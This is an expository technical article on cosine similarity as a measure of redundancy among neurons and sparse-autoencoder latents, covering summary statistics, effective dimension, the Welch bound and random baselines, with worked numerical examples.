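# Cosine similarity as a measure of redundancy between neurons: what its mean and spread show

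## Which vectors are compared and what redundancy can mean

Cosine similarity is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Researchers use it to judge whether parts of a neural network duplicate one another. A neural network is a program built from many small components, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a connection strength (a weight), adds up the products, usually adds a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a simple function to produce its activation. One common function, the ReLU, turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the network's outputs fit a large set of examples. Nobody decides in advance what each neuron will compute, so several can end up computing much the same thing.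 Knowing how often this happens is useful to anyone who wants to shrink the network or understand it.

Researchers usually start with n units, where a unit is any single component under study, and describe each with a vector, or list of numbers. They compute the cosine similarity of every pair and report the mean of the n(n − 1)/2 values, perhaps with their standard deviation. A layer of 768 neurons has 294,528 pairs, so one or two summary numbers are convenient. Researchers tend to interpret a high mean as overlap and a low mean as a sign that the units are distinct.

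Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, spread a fixed number of weights over more neurons and took a lower mean cosine as a sign of less polysemanticity, in which one neuron serves several purposes. Guichard and Nichele (2026), in *Neural Cellular Automata Learn General Features in their Hidden Channels*, drew a different conclusion from the same kind of number. Their network is a grid of cells that update based on their neighbours, and each cell has five hidden values, or channels. The average cosine over the ten pairs of channels settled near zero, which they took as confirmation that the network eliminates redundancy and gives each channel a specialised role. They did not report what the average would be for five unrelated channels. Redundancy, in which several units do the same job, is also a different fault from polysemanticity, and a network could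 have either without the other.

### Cosine similarity and correlation

The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. For a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3), the dot product is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96, which corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees. The vector (−4, 3) is orthogonal to a, so their cosine is 0. The vector (−3, −4) points in the opposite direction to a, so their cosine is −1. Multiplying b by ten leaves its cosine with a at 0.96, because the dot product and the length of b both grow tenfold. A strong unit and a weak unit with the same pattern therefore count as identical under this measure.

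Pearson correlation, the usual statistical measure of whether two quantities rise and fall together, is the cosine similarity of two vectors after subtracting each vector's own average. Subtracting the averages can change the sign of the result. Suppose one unit has activations 1, 2 and 3 on three inputs, and another has 3, 2 and 1. The dot product is 10 and each squared length is 14, so the cosine is 10/14, or about 0.71. After subtracting the average of 2, the vectors become (−1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, −1), whose cosine is −1. The original cosine is positive because both units are positive on every input, even though one rises as the other falls. Papers don't always distinguish the two measures. *On Correlation of Features Extracted by Deep Neural Networks* (2019), for instance, computes cosines between weight vectors without centring them and calls the results correlations.

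### The vectors a unit can have

The most direct choice is the incoming weight vector, the weights a neuron applies to the layer before it, because it describes what activates the neuron. The outgoing weight vector contains the weights through which the neuron's activation reaches the next layer, so it describes the neuron's effect. Two neurons with similar incoming vectors need not have similar outgoing vectors, or vice versa. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) reports cosines from about −0.8 to about 0.8 between the incoming and outgoing vectors of the same neuron in language models from the GPT-2 family. In almost all the neurons that fire very often, the two vectors point in nearly opposite directions.

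An activation profile describes a neuron by its activations over a set of inputs rather than by its weights. In *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) ran roughly 44,000 words and word-like tokens through two language models, BERT and XLNet, and recorded each neuron's value on every token. They then compared the neurons by Pearson correlation. The result depends on the inputs as well as on the network. Suppose one neuron has a nonzero weight only on the first input number, and another has a nonzero weight only on the second. Their incoming weight vectors have cosine 0, but if those two weights are equal and the two input numbers are always equal in the data, the neurons have identical profiles.

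A vector can also represent a neuron's apparent meaning. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, collected the image patches that activate a neuron most strongly, fed them to a second model (such as CLIP) that places images with similar content close together, and averaged the resulting vectors. Comparing two of these averages shows how similar the neurons' apparent subject matter is, as the second model represents it. They warn that two neurons can match here and still have different functions. For example, zebra stripes and striped boarfish stripes are alike in meaning, but a network that has to tell the two animals apart may need a separate detector for each.

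### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Much recent work compares units that researchers extract from a network after training, because single neurons turned out to be hard to study. A feature is any property of the input that the network represents, such as a text being in French. With one neuron per feature, a layer of 768 neurons could represent only 768 features. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly, which works as long as few features are active at once.

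Three features can be packed into two dimensions by placing them 120 degrees apart, so that every pair has a cosine of −0.5. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a score for such arrangements called feature capacity, which is a direction's squared overlap with itself divided by the sum of its squared overlaps with all the directions, including itself. Each of the three features scores 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3, while a direction at right angles to all the others would score 1. No feature repeats another here. Their cosines are non-zero because three directions can't all be at right angles to one another in two dimensions.

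A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to undo the packing. It rewrites a layer's activations x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry, called a latent, has an encoder direction and a decoder direction. The SAE subtracts a fixed offset from x, takes the dot product with the latent's encoder direction, adds a bias and applies a function such as the ReLU. If the result is positive, the latent fires, and the SAE adds that amount of the latent's decoder direction to its reconstruction of x. The SAE is trained to reconstruct x accurately while keeping the number of active latents small. The average number active on one input is called L0. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) examines SAEs with between about 4,000 and 128,000 latents.

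The encoder direction determines when a latent fires, and the decoder direction is what it adds to the SAE's output. For this reason, Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, treat a latent as the pair of vectors, whereas earlier work usually identified it with the decoder direction alone. They found the two vectors closely aligned in SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. But in SAEs for the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, many encoder vectors matched a recognisable group of words and hardly any decoder vectors did.

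Zhang and Wang argue that a test of redundancy should use the decoder. They say that two latents with the same encoder direction would fire on the same inputs with the same strength (this also requires equal biases), so the SAE could merge them into one latent whose decoder direction is the sum of the two. The reconstruction would be unchanged and fewer latents would be active, so training already discourages such duplicates. But the standard training objective does not directly discourage two latents from having the same decoder direction and firing on different inputs.

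Two latents can be nearly redundant in their effect on a model's output while detecting mostly different inputs. Zhang and Wang give an example from an SAE on the small language model Pythia-160M, in which one latent fires at "the" and another at possessives such as "whose". The latents' decoder vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.74, and their encoder vectors 0.21. In a sample of text, the latents fired 316 and 57 times, but only 7 times together. When Zhang and Wang added each decoder direction to the model's activations, both raised the model's score for the same next word by similar amounts.

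Decoder cosines can also mislead when a latent rarely fires. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that an SAE can learn a correct decoder direction while the matching encoder almost never activates the latent, because a competing latent activates instead. The decoder cosine then describes a latent that the SAE hardly uses.

### The summary statistics in use

Whatever the vectors, their pairwise cosines have to be summarized. For example, four units with the vectors (1, 0), (4, 3), (0, 1) and (−1, 0) have the six pairwise cosines 0.8, 0, −1, 0.6, −0.8 and 0.

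| Statistic | Calculation | Value for the four units |
|---|---|---|
| Signed mean | Average of the cosines, so that positive and negative values cancel | −0.07 |
| Mean absolute cosine | Average of the cosines with minus signs dropped | 0.53 |
| Mean squared cosine | Average of the squared cosines | 0.44 |
| Spread | Standard deviation of the cosines | 0.66 |
| Nearest-neighbour cosine | Each unit's highest cosine with any other unit, averaged over the units | 0.55 |

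By the signed mean alone, these four units look unrelated, although (1, 0) and (−1, 0) point in opposite directions and (1, 0) and (4, 3) are less than 40 degrees apart. Kong and colleagues averaged the signed cosines of all pairs. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026), which uses feature directions to predict a model's errors, gives a formula for the mean absolute cosine and also reports the smallest and largest similarities. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) uses the mean squared cosine, which it calls mean square overlap. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) uses the same measure to set an upper bound on the share of pairs that can have a high cosine.

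Dreyer and colleagues define redundancy as the average nearest-neighbour cosine. This fits the everyday idea of a duplicate better than a mean over all pairs, since one duplicate is enough to make a unit redundant. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) instead uses each latent's largest cosine in magnitude, so an exact opposite counts as a close neighbour. In the example, the average magnitude is 0.85 because (1, 0) and (−1, 0) are now matched with each other.

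A plus-or-minus figure beside a mean cosine can describe how much the pairs differ, or how much the mean varied between repeated training runs. Kong and colleagues' error bars show variation between runs. They are standard errors over repeated trials, with five trials in the experiments on logic problems. Plotting the whole distribution avoids this ambiguity. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) did this for correlations between units in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, while varying a penalty on the weights. A mild penalty moved more of the first layer's correlations close to zero, whereas stronger penalties shifted those of deeper layers towards intermediate values.

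### Four senses of redundancy

The word "redundant" covers at least four conditions in this literature, and a cosine bears on them to very different degrees.

The narrowest meaning of redundancy is near-duplication, where two units have almost the same vector. If one ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias are a positive multiple of another's, a single neuron can replace both exactly, as *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (2025) states and *Efficient and Flexible Method for Reducing Moderate-size Deep Neural Networks with Condensation* (2024) derives. Suppose the second neuron's weights and bias are all double the first's. Its activation is then 2a whenever the first neuron's is a. If a neuron in the next layer weights the first by 5 and the second by 3, it receives 5×a + 3×2a = 11a, so the first neuron alone could replace both if its outgoing weight were 11. A cosine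 of −1 allows no such merger, since two ReLU neurons with opposite weights and no bias never fire together. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* reports many neurons that seemed to be copies of one another, including 105 tied to the marker that opens a text, but a comparison of weights found very few literal duplicates.

Redundancy can also belong to a group of units, even when no two of them are alike. Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019), in *Frivolous Units*, call a unit "redundant" only if it is linearly dependent on others, meaning that some weighted sum of their activations reproduces its own. Zollikofer, Egressy and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Pairwise Correlations*, give an example with 100 independent units, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and one more unit equal to their sum divided by 10. The added unit has a correlation of only 0.1 with each of the others, which are uncorrelated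 with one another, so the average absolute correlation over all 5,050 pairs is about 0.002. Yet any one of the 101 activations can be calculated exactly from the other 100. Han, Huang and Qin (2017), in *Automatically Redundant Features Removal for Unsupervised Feature Selection via Sparse Feature Graph*, addressed the same problem in columns of data by scoring pairs by their squared cosine and searching separately for columns that a combination of several others could reproduce.

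A looser condition is that two units share information about the inputs, so that knowing one's activation helps to predict the other's, whether the relationship is linear or not. Dalvi and colleagues treat a high absolute correlation as a sign that two neurons encode very similar information, but a low correlation doesn't show that they share little. If one unit takes the values −1, 0 and 1 on three equally common inputs, and a second takes the squares of those values, their correlation is exactly 0, although the first unit determines the second completely. The second doesn't determine the first, so this kind of redundancy can hold in only one direction. To catch such cases, Zollikofer and colleagues train a small neural network to predict each unit from all the others.

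People who want a smaller network mostly care whether a unit is dispensable, meaning that the network works as well without it. *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023) measures dispensability by the fraction of neurons one can discard while performance on a task stays within a chosen tolerance. Casper and colleagues prove by construction that neither dispensability nor duplication implies the other. Suppose a unit has activation u and an outgoing weight of 2, and we replace it with two exact copies weighted by 51 and −49. The output is still 2u and the copies have a cosine of 1, but deleting the second copy changes the output to 51u unless we also correct the remaining weight. For the opposite case, Casper and colleagues add units whose activations have a cosine of 0 with those of every other unit in the layer, and set their outgoing weights to zero. Deleting all the added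 units leaves the output unchanged.

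## What the mean and the spread determine mathematically

The signed mean and the spread of the pairwise cosines obey exact identities for any set of vectors. Cosines don't depend on length, so we can rescale every unit's vector to length 1, which makes the cosine of two units equal to their dot product. Let n be the number of units, and let μ (mu) and σ (sigma) be the signed mean and the spread of the cosines over all pairs.

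### The signed mean and the average vector

Adding the n vectors coordinate by coordinate and dividing by n gives their average vector, m. Its length R is 1 if all the vectors are identical and 0 if they cancel out completely. The sum of the vectors is n times m, so its squared length is n²R². That squared length is also the dot product of the sum with itself, which multiplies out into n² smaller dot products, much as (a + b)² multiplies out into four terms. In n of them a vector meets itself, which gives 1. The other n(n − 1) are cosines between different units, and they add up to n(n − 1)μ. Therefore

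n²R² = n + n(n − 1)μ,

which rearranges to

μ = (nR² − 1)/(n − 1).

We can check the formula on the four units tabulated earlier. Rescaled to length 1, they are (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Their average is (0.2, 0.4), so R² is 0.2 and the formula gives (0.8 − 1)/3, or about −0.07, as in the table.

For a given number of units, then, the signed mean depends only on R, the length of the average vector m, and not on how the units are arranged around m or how many dimensions they occupy. With many units it is almost exactly R². A signed mean of 0.1 corresponds to an average vector of length 0.32, which is also the average cosine between the units and m. *Does a Shared Temperature Imply a Shared Angular Scale* (2026) derives the same expression for unit vectors drawn independently from a population. On average, the expression equals the squared length of the population's average vector,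 whatever the sample size. R² alone is slightly too high on average because it includes the dot product of each vector with itself.

Because R² cannot be negative, the identity also implies that the signed mean μ cannot fall below −1/(n − 1). This minimum is −0.25 for the five channels that Guichard and Nichele studied and about −0.0013 for a layer of 768 neurons. The signed mean of a large layer therefore cannot be far below zero, even if many units point in opposite directions.

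The signed mean can be zero even when no two units are orthogonal. Suppose four units lie on a single line, three of them copies of a vector v and the fourth equal to −v. Three of the six pairs have a cosine of 1 and the other three have a cosine of −1, so the signed mean is 0 and the spread is 1. A large layer with 5,050 copies of v and 4,950 copies of −v also has a signed mean of exactly 0.

Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021), in *IsoScore*, illustrated the problem with clouds of points centred on the origin. One was round, and another had 75 times as much variance along one axis as along the other. Both had the average cosine of a perfectly even spread. Researchers still interpret low averages as a sign that vectors are well separated. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026), for example, does this, although it also reports a second measure.

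### Subtracting the average vector

The signed mean measures only a shared direction, so subtracting the average vector from every unit removes what it measured. The new average vector is zero, and if the remaining vectors all have the same length, the identity gives μ = −1/(n − 1) for every arrangement. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, proved this and therefore withdrew some earlier results that had treated a mean cosine near −1/(n − 1) as evidence that a language model's word categories were all equally far apart. The subtraction alone would have produced that number. Abrahao recommends looking at the spread of the cosines instead, since it is zero only if the angles are all equal.

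Unequal lengths after subtracting the average can change the mean cosine. For example, three copies of v and one of −v have an average of v/2, and subtracting it leaves three copies of v/2 and one of −3v/2. The pairwise cosines are still 1 and −1, so their mean is still 0, whereas equal lengths after the subtraction would have given −1/3.

*Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) shows how large the effect of a shared direction can be. When the activations were grouped into clusters, centring them reduced the mean cosine between cluster centres from 0.362 to 0.002 in the language model Pythia-160M, and from 0.298 to −0.001 in the vision model DINOv2. The drop is good evidence that the original values came from a shared offset. The final values are also consistent with centres spread evenly in all directions, as the paper says, but they are only weak evidence for this, because centring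 also pushes the mean towards zero when the centres are spread unevenly.

### The spread and the effective dimension

Knowing the spread as well as the mean lets us estimate how many directions the units occupy. The cosines of n units form an n × n table called the Gram matrix, where the entry in row i and column j is the cosine between units i and j. Its diagonal entries are all 1.

The eigenvalues of the table describe how the units are distributed over directions. For any axis through the origin, we can add up the squares of the units' coordinates along it. The largest total that any axis gives is the first eigenvalue, λ₁. The largest total among axes orthogonal to that first axis is λ₂, and so on. Each unit has length 1, so by Pythagoras its squared coordinates add up to 1, and the eigenvalues add up to n.

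The squares of the eigenvalues also have a known total, which is the sum of the squares of all n² entries in the table. Each cosine is a sum of products of coordinates, one product per axis, so squaring the cosines and adding them up produces terms for single axes and terms for pairs of different axes. With axes chosen in this way, the terms for pairs cancel, leaving λ₁² + λ₂² + … . *Low coherence unit norm tight frames* (2018) calls this sum the frame potential.

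The effective dimension, or participation ratio, is

D = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

If the units are spread equally over q axes, each eigenvalue is n/q and D is q. If the units lie on one line, D is 1. If they are spread unevenly over the q axes, D is between 1 and q, which is why *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes the measure as a softer count of eigenvalues. D cannot exceed the rank, which is the number of nonzero eigenvalues, as *A Gauge Theory of Superposition* (2026) notes.

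It only remains to put in the mean and the spread. The numerator is n². The denominator is n for the diagonal plus n(n − 1) times the mean squared cosine, and the mean of the squares of any set of numbers equals the square of their mean plus the square of their standard deviation. So the mean squared cosine is μ² + σ², and

D = n / (1 + (n − 1)(μ² + σ²)).

*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. Three features, "rock", "paper" and "scissors", point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, and "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along an axis perpendicular to the triangle's plane. The eigenvalues are 1.5, 1.5 and 2, so D is 25/8.5, or 2.94. Of the ten pairwise cosines, three are −0.5, one is −1 and six are 0. Their squares average 0.175, so the formula gives 5/(1 + 4 × 0.175), which is also 2.94.

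The effective dimension equals n times the harmonic mean of the feature capacities described earlier. Three features placed 120 degrees apart each have a capacity of 2/3, so their effective dimension is 3 × 2/3 = 2, the dimension of the plane they lie in.

D depends only on the squares of the cosines, so reversing the sign of a unit's vector leaves it unchanged. For example, three copies of v and one of −v have μ = 0 and σ = 1. Reversing the last vector gives four identical units, with μ = 1 and σ = 0. Both sets have an effective dimension of 4/(1 + 3) = 1. D correctly measures how many axes the units occupy, but it doesn't show whether two ReLU neurons can be merged, because it treats a cosine of −1, which rules out merging, the same as a cosine of 1.

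The mean and the effective dimension can even move in opposite directions. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) compared answers from 15 language models to prompts such as a request for a metaphor about time. It represented each answer by a vector and averaged the vectors for each model. Of five rewordings of the prompts, four slightly raised the mean cosine between the models' averages, as if the models had become more alike. Yet all five rewordings increased the participation ratio, by between 2 and 28 per cent. The averages stayed in a narrow cone but filled more of the directions inside it. (The participation ratio in this study describes the averages after centring, without rescaling them to length 1.)

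### Small cosines and shared directions

Suppose the pairwise cosines among 10,000 units have a signed mean of 0 and a spread of 0.03. A cosine of 0.03 corresponds to an angle of 88.3 degrees, so a typical pair is almost orthogonal. The effective dimension is still only about 10,000/10, or 1,000, because each unit's squared cosine with itself is 1 and its squared cosines with the other 9,999 units add up to about 9 on average (9,999 × 0.0009).

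Small overlaps also add up when a network reads a feature. Svozil (2026), in *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy*, considers a network that stores several active features as a sum of their directions and reads one of them with a dot product. Every other active feature adds an error proportional to its cosine with the one being read. If 100 others are active at equal strength, with cosines of about 0.03 in size and random signs, the typical error is √100 × 0.03, or 0.3 of the signal. If the errors all have the same sign, they add up to 3 times the signal.

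Now suppose the 10,000 units have a signed mean of 0.1 and no spread, so every cosine is exactly 0.1. The effective dimension is 10,000/(1 + 9,999 × 0.01), or about 99. That is a tenth of the previous figure, although these units have far more variety. The result is so low because the formula squares the eigenvalues, which makes the largest one dominate. That eigenvalue is about 1,001, a tenth of the total, and belongs to the one direction all the units share. The other nine tenths are divided equally among 9,999 directions, each with an eigenvalue of 0.9.

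Subtracting the average vector leaves vectors that all have the same length and the same pairwise cosine, −1/9,999, and their effective dimension is 9,999. In the example with a spread of 0.03, the average vector has a length of 0.01, and subtracting it leaves the effective dimension at about 1,000. The effective dimension is therefore worth calculating both before and after the subtraction. A large increase points to one shared direction, whereas a value that stays low means that the units are crowded into few dimensions.

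In *Stimuli reduce the dimensionality of cortical activity*, Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera (2015) derived the same limit for correlations between neurons recorded in rats. If all the neurons have equal variance and every pair has the correlation ρ (rho), the effective dimension stays below 1/ρ² however many neurons one records. For ρ = 0.1, that limit is 100. If the neurons instead form Q equal clusters, with correlation ρ inside each cluster and none between clusters, the limit is Q/ρ².

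It's easy to subtract the wrong average from activation profiles. Removing a shared direction means subtracting the average activation across units on each input, whereas Pearson correlation subtracts each unit's average across inputs. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* calls the dimensionality after the first subtraction "neuron dimensionality" and the dimensionality after the second "task dimensionality".

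IsoScore, the alternative that Rudman and colleagues proposed, is closely related. They defined it by comparing the variances of the centred data along its principal axes with a perfectly even distribution. Their formula simplifies to (D − 1)/(d − 1), where d is the number of available dimensions and D is the participation ratio of those variances. The score is 0 when the data lie on a line and 1 when they vary equally in every dimension.

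### The Welch bound

Whether an effective dimension of 1,000 is low depends on how many dimensions the units had available. If the vectors have d coordinates, at most d eigenvalues can be greater than zero, so D cannot exceed d. Substituting the formula for D and rearranging gives a minimum for the mean squared cosine whenever n is greater than d:

μ² + σ² ≥ (n − d)/(d(n − 1)).

This is a form of the Welch bound. *Geometry of the Welch Bounds* (Datta, Howard and Cochran, 2009) derives it from the eigenvalues in much the same way. For 10,000 vectors in 1,000 dimensions, the minimum is 9,000/(1,000 × 9,999), or 0.0009, and its square root is 0.03. So the spread of 0.03 in the earlier example is almost exactly the lowest possible in 1,000 dimensions when the mean is zero. In 10,000 dimensions, the same 10,000 units could all be orthogonal, and a spread of 0.03 would mean that they were using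 only a tenth of the space.

When n is much larger than d, the minimum mean squared cosine approaches 1/d, which is also the average for random vectors. *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) therefore evaluates a set of feature directions by comparing its mean squared cosine with both the Welch bound and the random value.

A set of vectors reaches the minimum when its d eigenvalues are all equal. Mathematicians call such a set a unit-norm tight frame, and it can still contain duplicate vectors. For six units in three dimensions, the minimum mean squared cosine is 3/(3 × 5), or 0.2. Placing two units on each of three orthogonal axes reaches this minimum, with a cosine of 1 for three pairs and 0 for the other twelve. Every unit then has an exact duplicate. Placing the units along the six lines that join opposite corners of an icosahedron, a regular solid with 20 faces, also gives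 0.2, but every pair has a cosine of 0.45 or −0.45, so no unit has a duplicate. The effective dimension is 3 in both cases.

*Sparse Signal Processing with Frame Theory* (2012) points out that the name Welch bound also refers to a lower limit on the largest cosine. The largest squared cosine is at least the average squared cosine, so the largest cosine in magnitude is at least the square root of (n − d)/(d(n − 1)). A set of lines reaches this limit only if the eigenvalues are equal and every cosine has the same magnitude. The icosahedron's lines meet both requirements, which makes them an equiangular tight frame, but the duplicated axes do not.

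Such arrangements are rare. With real-number coordinates, they can exist only if n is at most d(d + 1)/2, according to *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, whose toy models come close to the bound for their most strongly represented features. The icosahedron's six lines are the most that three dimensions allow. Even with complex coordinates, some combinations of n and d have no equiangular tight frame, and *A Delsarte-Style Proof of the Bukh-Cox Bound* (2019) describes the general question of which combinations have one as open.

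### Four combinations of mean and spread

Each combination of mean and spread can arise in several ways, although people often interpret the two together, for example by taking a low mean with a small spread as a sign that the units are distinct. Each arrangement below has 10,000 units.

| Mean and spread | Arrangement | μ | σ | Effective dimension | Units with an exact copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
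| Low mean, small spread | All units orthogonal | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | None |
| Low mean, small spread | 5,000 orthogonal directions with two units on each | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 5,000 | All |
| Low mean, large spread | All units lean along one axis, half of them each way, and every cosine is 0.5 or −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 4 | None |
| Low mean, large spread | 5,050 copies of one vector and 4,950 of its opposite | 0 | 1 | 1 | All |
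| High mean, small spread | All units lean the same way, and every cosine is 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 4 | None |
| High mean, small spread | 10,000 copies of one vector | 1 | 0 | 1 | All |
| High mean, large spread | Two groups of 5,000, with cosines of 0.6 within a group and 0 between groups | 0.3 | 0.3 | 5.6 | None |
| High mean, large spread | Two orthogonal directions with 5,000 copies on each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | All |

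The two arrangements with a low mean and a small spread pose the biggest problem for the usual interpretation. When every unit has one duplicate, only 5,000 of almost 50 million pairs have a cosine of 1, so the duplicates barely affect either statistic. Yet deleting one unit from each duplicate pair would remove half the units without losing any direction. The nearest-neighbour cosine distinguishes the two arrangements because it is 1 for the duplicated units and 0 for the orthogonal ones.

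Even precise values of μ and σ don't determine how many units remain once exact copies are removed. The last arrangement in the table has a mean and a spread of 0.5. An arrangement of 7,071 copies of one vector and 2,929 units orthogonal to it and to one another has the same mean and spread to three decimal places, and its effective dimension is also 2.0. But removing exact copies leaves 2 units in the first arrangement and 2,930 in the second. The effective dimension gives little weight to the 2,929 unique units because each has an eigenvalue of 1, while the copies together have an eigenvalue of 7,071.

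### What pairs of units cannot reveal

A group of units can be redundant as a whole without the redundancy being visible in any single pair. One example is the set of vectors from the centre of a regular simplex to its corners. A regular simplex has d + 1 corners in d dimensions, so it is an equilateral triangle in two dimensions and a regular tetrahedron in three. By symmetry, the vectors add up to zero and every pair has the same cosine. Setting R = 0 and n = d + 1 in the first identity gives a cosine of −1/d. Yet each vector equals minus the sum of all the others, because together they add up to zero.

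With 1,000 vectors in 999 dimensions, every cosine is about −0.001, an angle of 90.06 degrees. Any one of the vectors can be calculated exactly from the other 999, but no single pair shows this redundancy. In the example from Zollikofer and colleagues, in which one unit was a scaled sum of 100 others, some pairs had a cosine of 0.1. Here the overlap is spread evenly across all the pairs, so none stands out.

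Changing the sign of these cosines removes the redundancy. If 1,000 vectors in 1,000 dimensions all have pairwise cosines of +1/999, none of them is a combination of the others. When all pairwise cosines among n vectors equal c, the table of cosines has one eigenvalue of 1 + (n − 1)c, and the rest are 1 − c. The first eigenvalue is 0 when c is −1/999, so the vectors are linearly dependent, but it is 2 when c is +1/999, and no eigenvalue is 0. The effective dimension is 999 in both cases because it depends only on the squared cosines. Detecting the dependence requires checking the full table of cosines for eigenvalues at or near zero.

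*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such a dependence, with red, green and blue represented by three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. Equal amounts of the three colours cancel out, so a dark red made of one third red and nothing else has the same representation as a salmon pink made of full red, two thirds green and two thirds blue. If the network only has to represent mixtures of at most two colours, no two mixtures share a representation. Whether a linear dependence does harm therefore depends on which features are active together, and the cosines between their directions contain no information about that.

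Linear dependence is unavoidable when there are more vectors than dimensions. In a 1,000-dimensional space, at most 1,000 of 10,000 decoder directions can be linearly independent, and the rest are linear combinations of those. Linear dependence in a large dictionary is therefore not a sign of waste.

The cosines also don't show why directions overlap. Ivanov and colleagues distinguish features that share dimensions only to save space from features that overlap because they are related. Unrelated topics that rarely occur in the same text can use the same dimensions, while the days of the week may share a small space because the network needs to represent their order. Three unrelated features packed into a plane can have the same pairwise cosines of −0.5 as the related features rock, paper and scissors.

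## What values to expect from chance and from shared offsets

A mean cosine of 0.3 is common for the activation profiles of unrelated ReLU neurons but would be highly unusual for unrelated weight vectors in 1,000 dimensions. To interpret an observed value, we therefore need a baseline, the value the same statistic takes when the structure we are looking for is absent.

### Random directions

The simplest baseline treats each unit as a random direction in d dimensions. The expected cosine is zero because every direction is as likely as its opposite. If we choose the axes so that one of two vectors lies along the first axis, their cosine is the first coordinate of the other vector, rescaled to length 1. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages 1/d. The spread (standard deviation) of the cosine is therefore 1/√d. *LLM Layers Immediately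 Correct Each Other* (2026) uses the same argument for vectors with normally distributed coordinates.

For two random directions in d dimensions, the probability density at a cosine of c is proportional to (1 − c²) raised to the power (d − 3)/2. In three dimensions that power is 0, so all values from −1 to 1 are equally likely. By 100 dimensions the distribution is close to a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d. The average distance from zero in a normal distribution like this is √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations, so the mean absolute cosine is about √(2/(πd)).

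The nearest-neighbour cosine also depends on the number of units, n. For any one unit, the cosines with the others are independent draws from this distribution. The highest of n draws from a normal distribution lies roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean, so the nearest-neighbour cosine is about √(2 ln n / d).

| Statistic | d = 100 | d = 1,000 | d = 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed mean | 0 | 0 | 0 |
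| Spread | 0.100 | 0.032 | 0.016 |
| Mean absolute cosine | 0.080 | 0.025 | 0.013 |
| Nearest-neighbour cosine, 1,000 units | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.059 |
| Nearest-neighbour cosine, 10,000 units | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.068 |
| Nearest-neighbour cosine, 100,000 units | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.076 |

The nearest-neighbour formula gives slightly too high an estimate at these sizes. For 10,000 units it uses 4.3 standard deviations, but the highest of 10,000 normal draws averages about 3.9. In 1,000 dimensions, the expected nearest-neighbour similarity is therefore closer to 0.12 than 0.14. Simulating random vectors with the same n and d avoids the approximation and takes a few lines of code.

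The number of units matters less than the number of dimensions, but it still matters when comparing dictionaries of different sizes. In 768 dimensions, going from 4,000 to 128,000 random directions raises the nearest-neighbour cosine given by the formula from 0.15 to 0.18. A larger SAE would therefore look slightly more redundant on this measure even if its latents were unrelated.

In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) used the random-direction baseline to test whether texts written by language models differ from human-written versions in a consistent direction. Their vectors had 768 dimensions, so cosines between random pairs have a standard deviation of 0.0361. They treated cosines more than three standard deviations from zero (beyond about ±0.108) as unusually strong alignment. More than 99.7 per cent of random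 pairs fall inside that range.

This threshold suits a comparison chosen in advance, but not a search through a whole layer. A set of 768 random directions in 768 dimensions has 294,528 pairs, so about 800 would fall outside the range by chance, and the highest cosine would be about 0.17. Finding a few hundred "significantly similar" pairs in a layer of this size would therefore not be evidence of redundancy.

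The baseline also helps interpret the average cosine between Guichard and Nichele's five channels. If each channel is positive as often as negative, unrelated channels have an expected average cosine of zero. An average near zero is therefore consistent with specialised channels, but also with channels that were never redundant. To show that training eliminated redundancy, one would need to know how much there was before training.

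### When the vectors favour some directions

Trained networks rarely use all directions equally. If the vectors come from a distribution centred on the origin, we can replace d by the effective dimension of that distribution. The formula is the participation ratio again, with the eigenvalues now being the variances along the distribution's principal axes, as in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*

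The substitution works because the dot product of two independent vectors has an average square equal to the sum of the squared variances, while each squared length averages the sum of the variances. The squared cosine is therefore about

(v₁² + v₂² + …) / (v₁ + v₂ + …)² = 1/D,

where v₁, v₂ and so on are the variances. The spread is about 1/√D.

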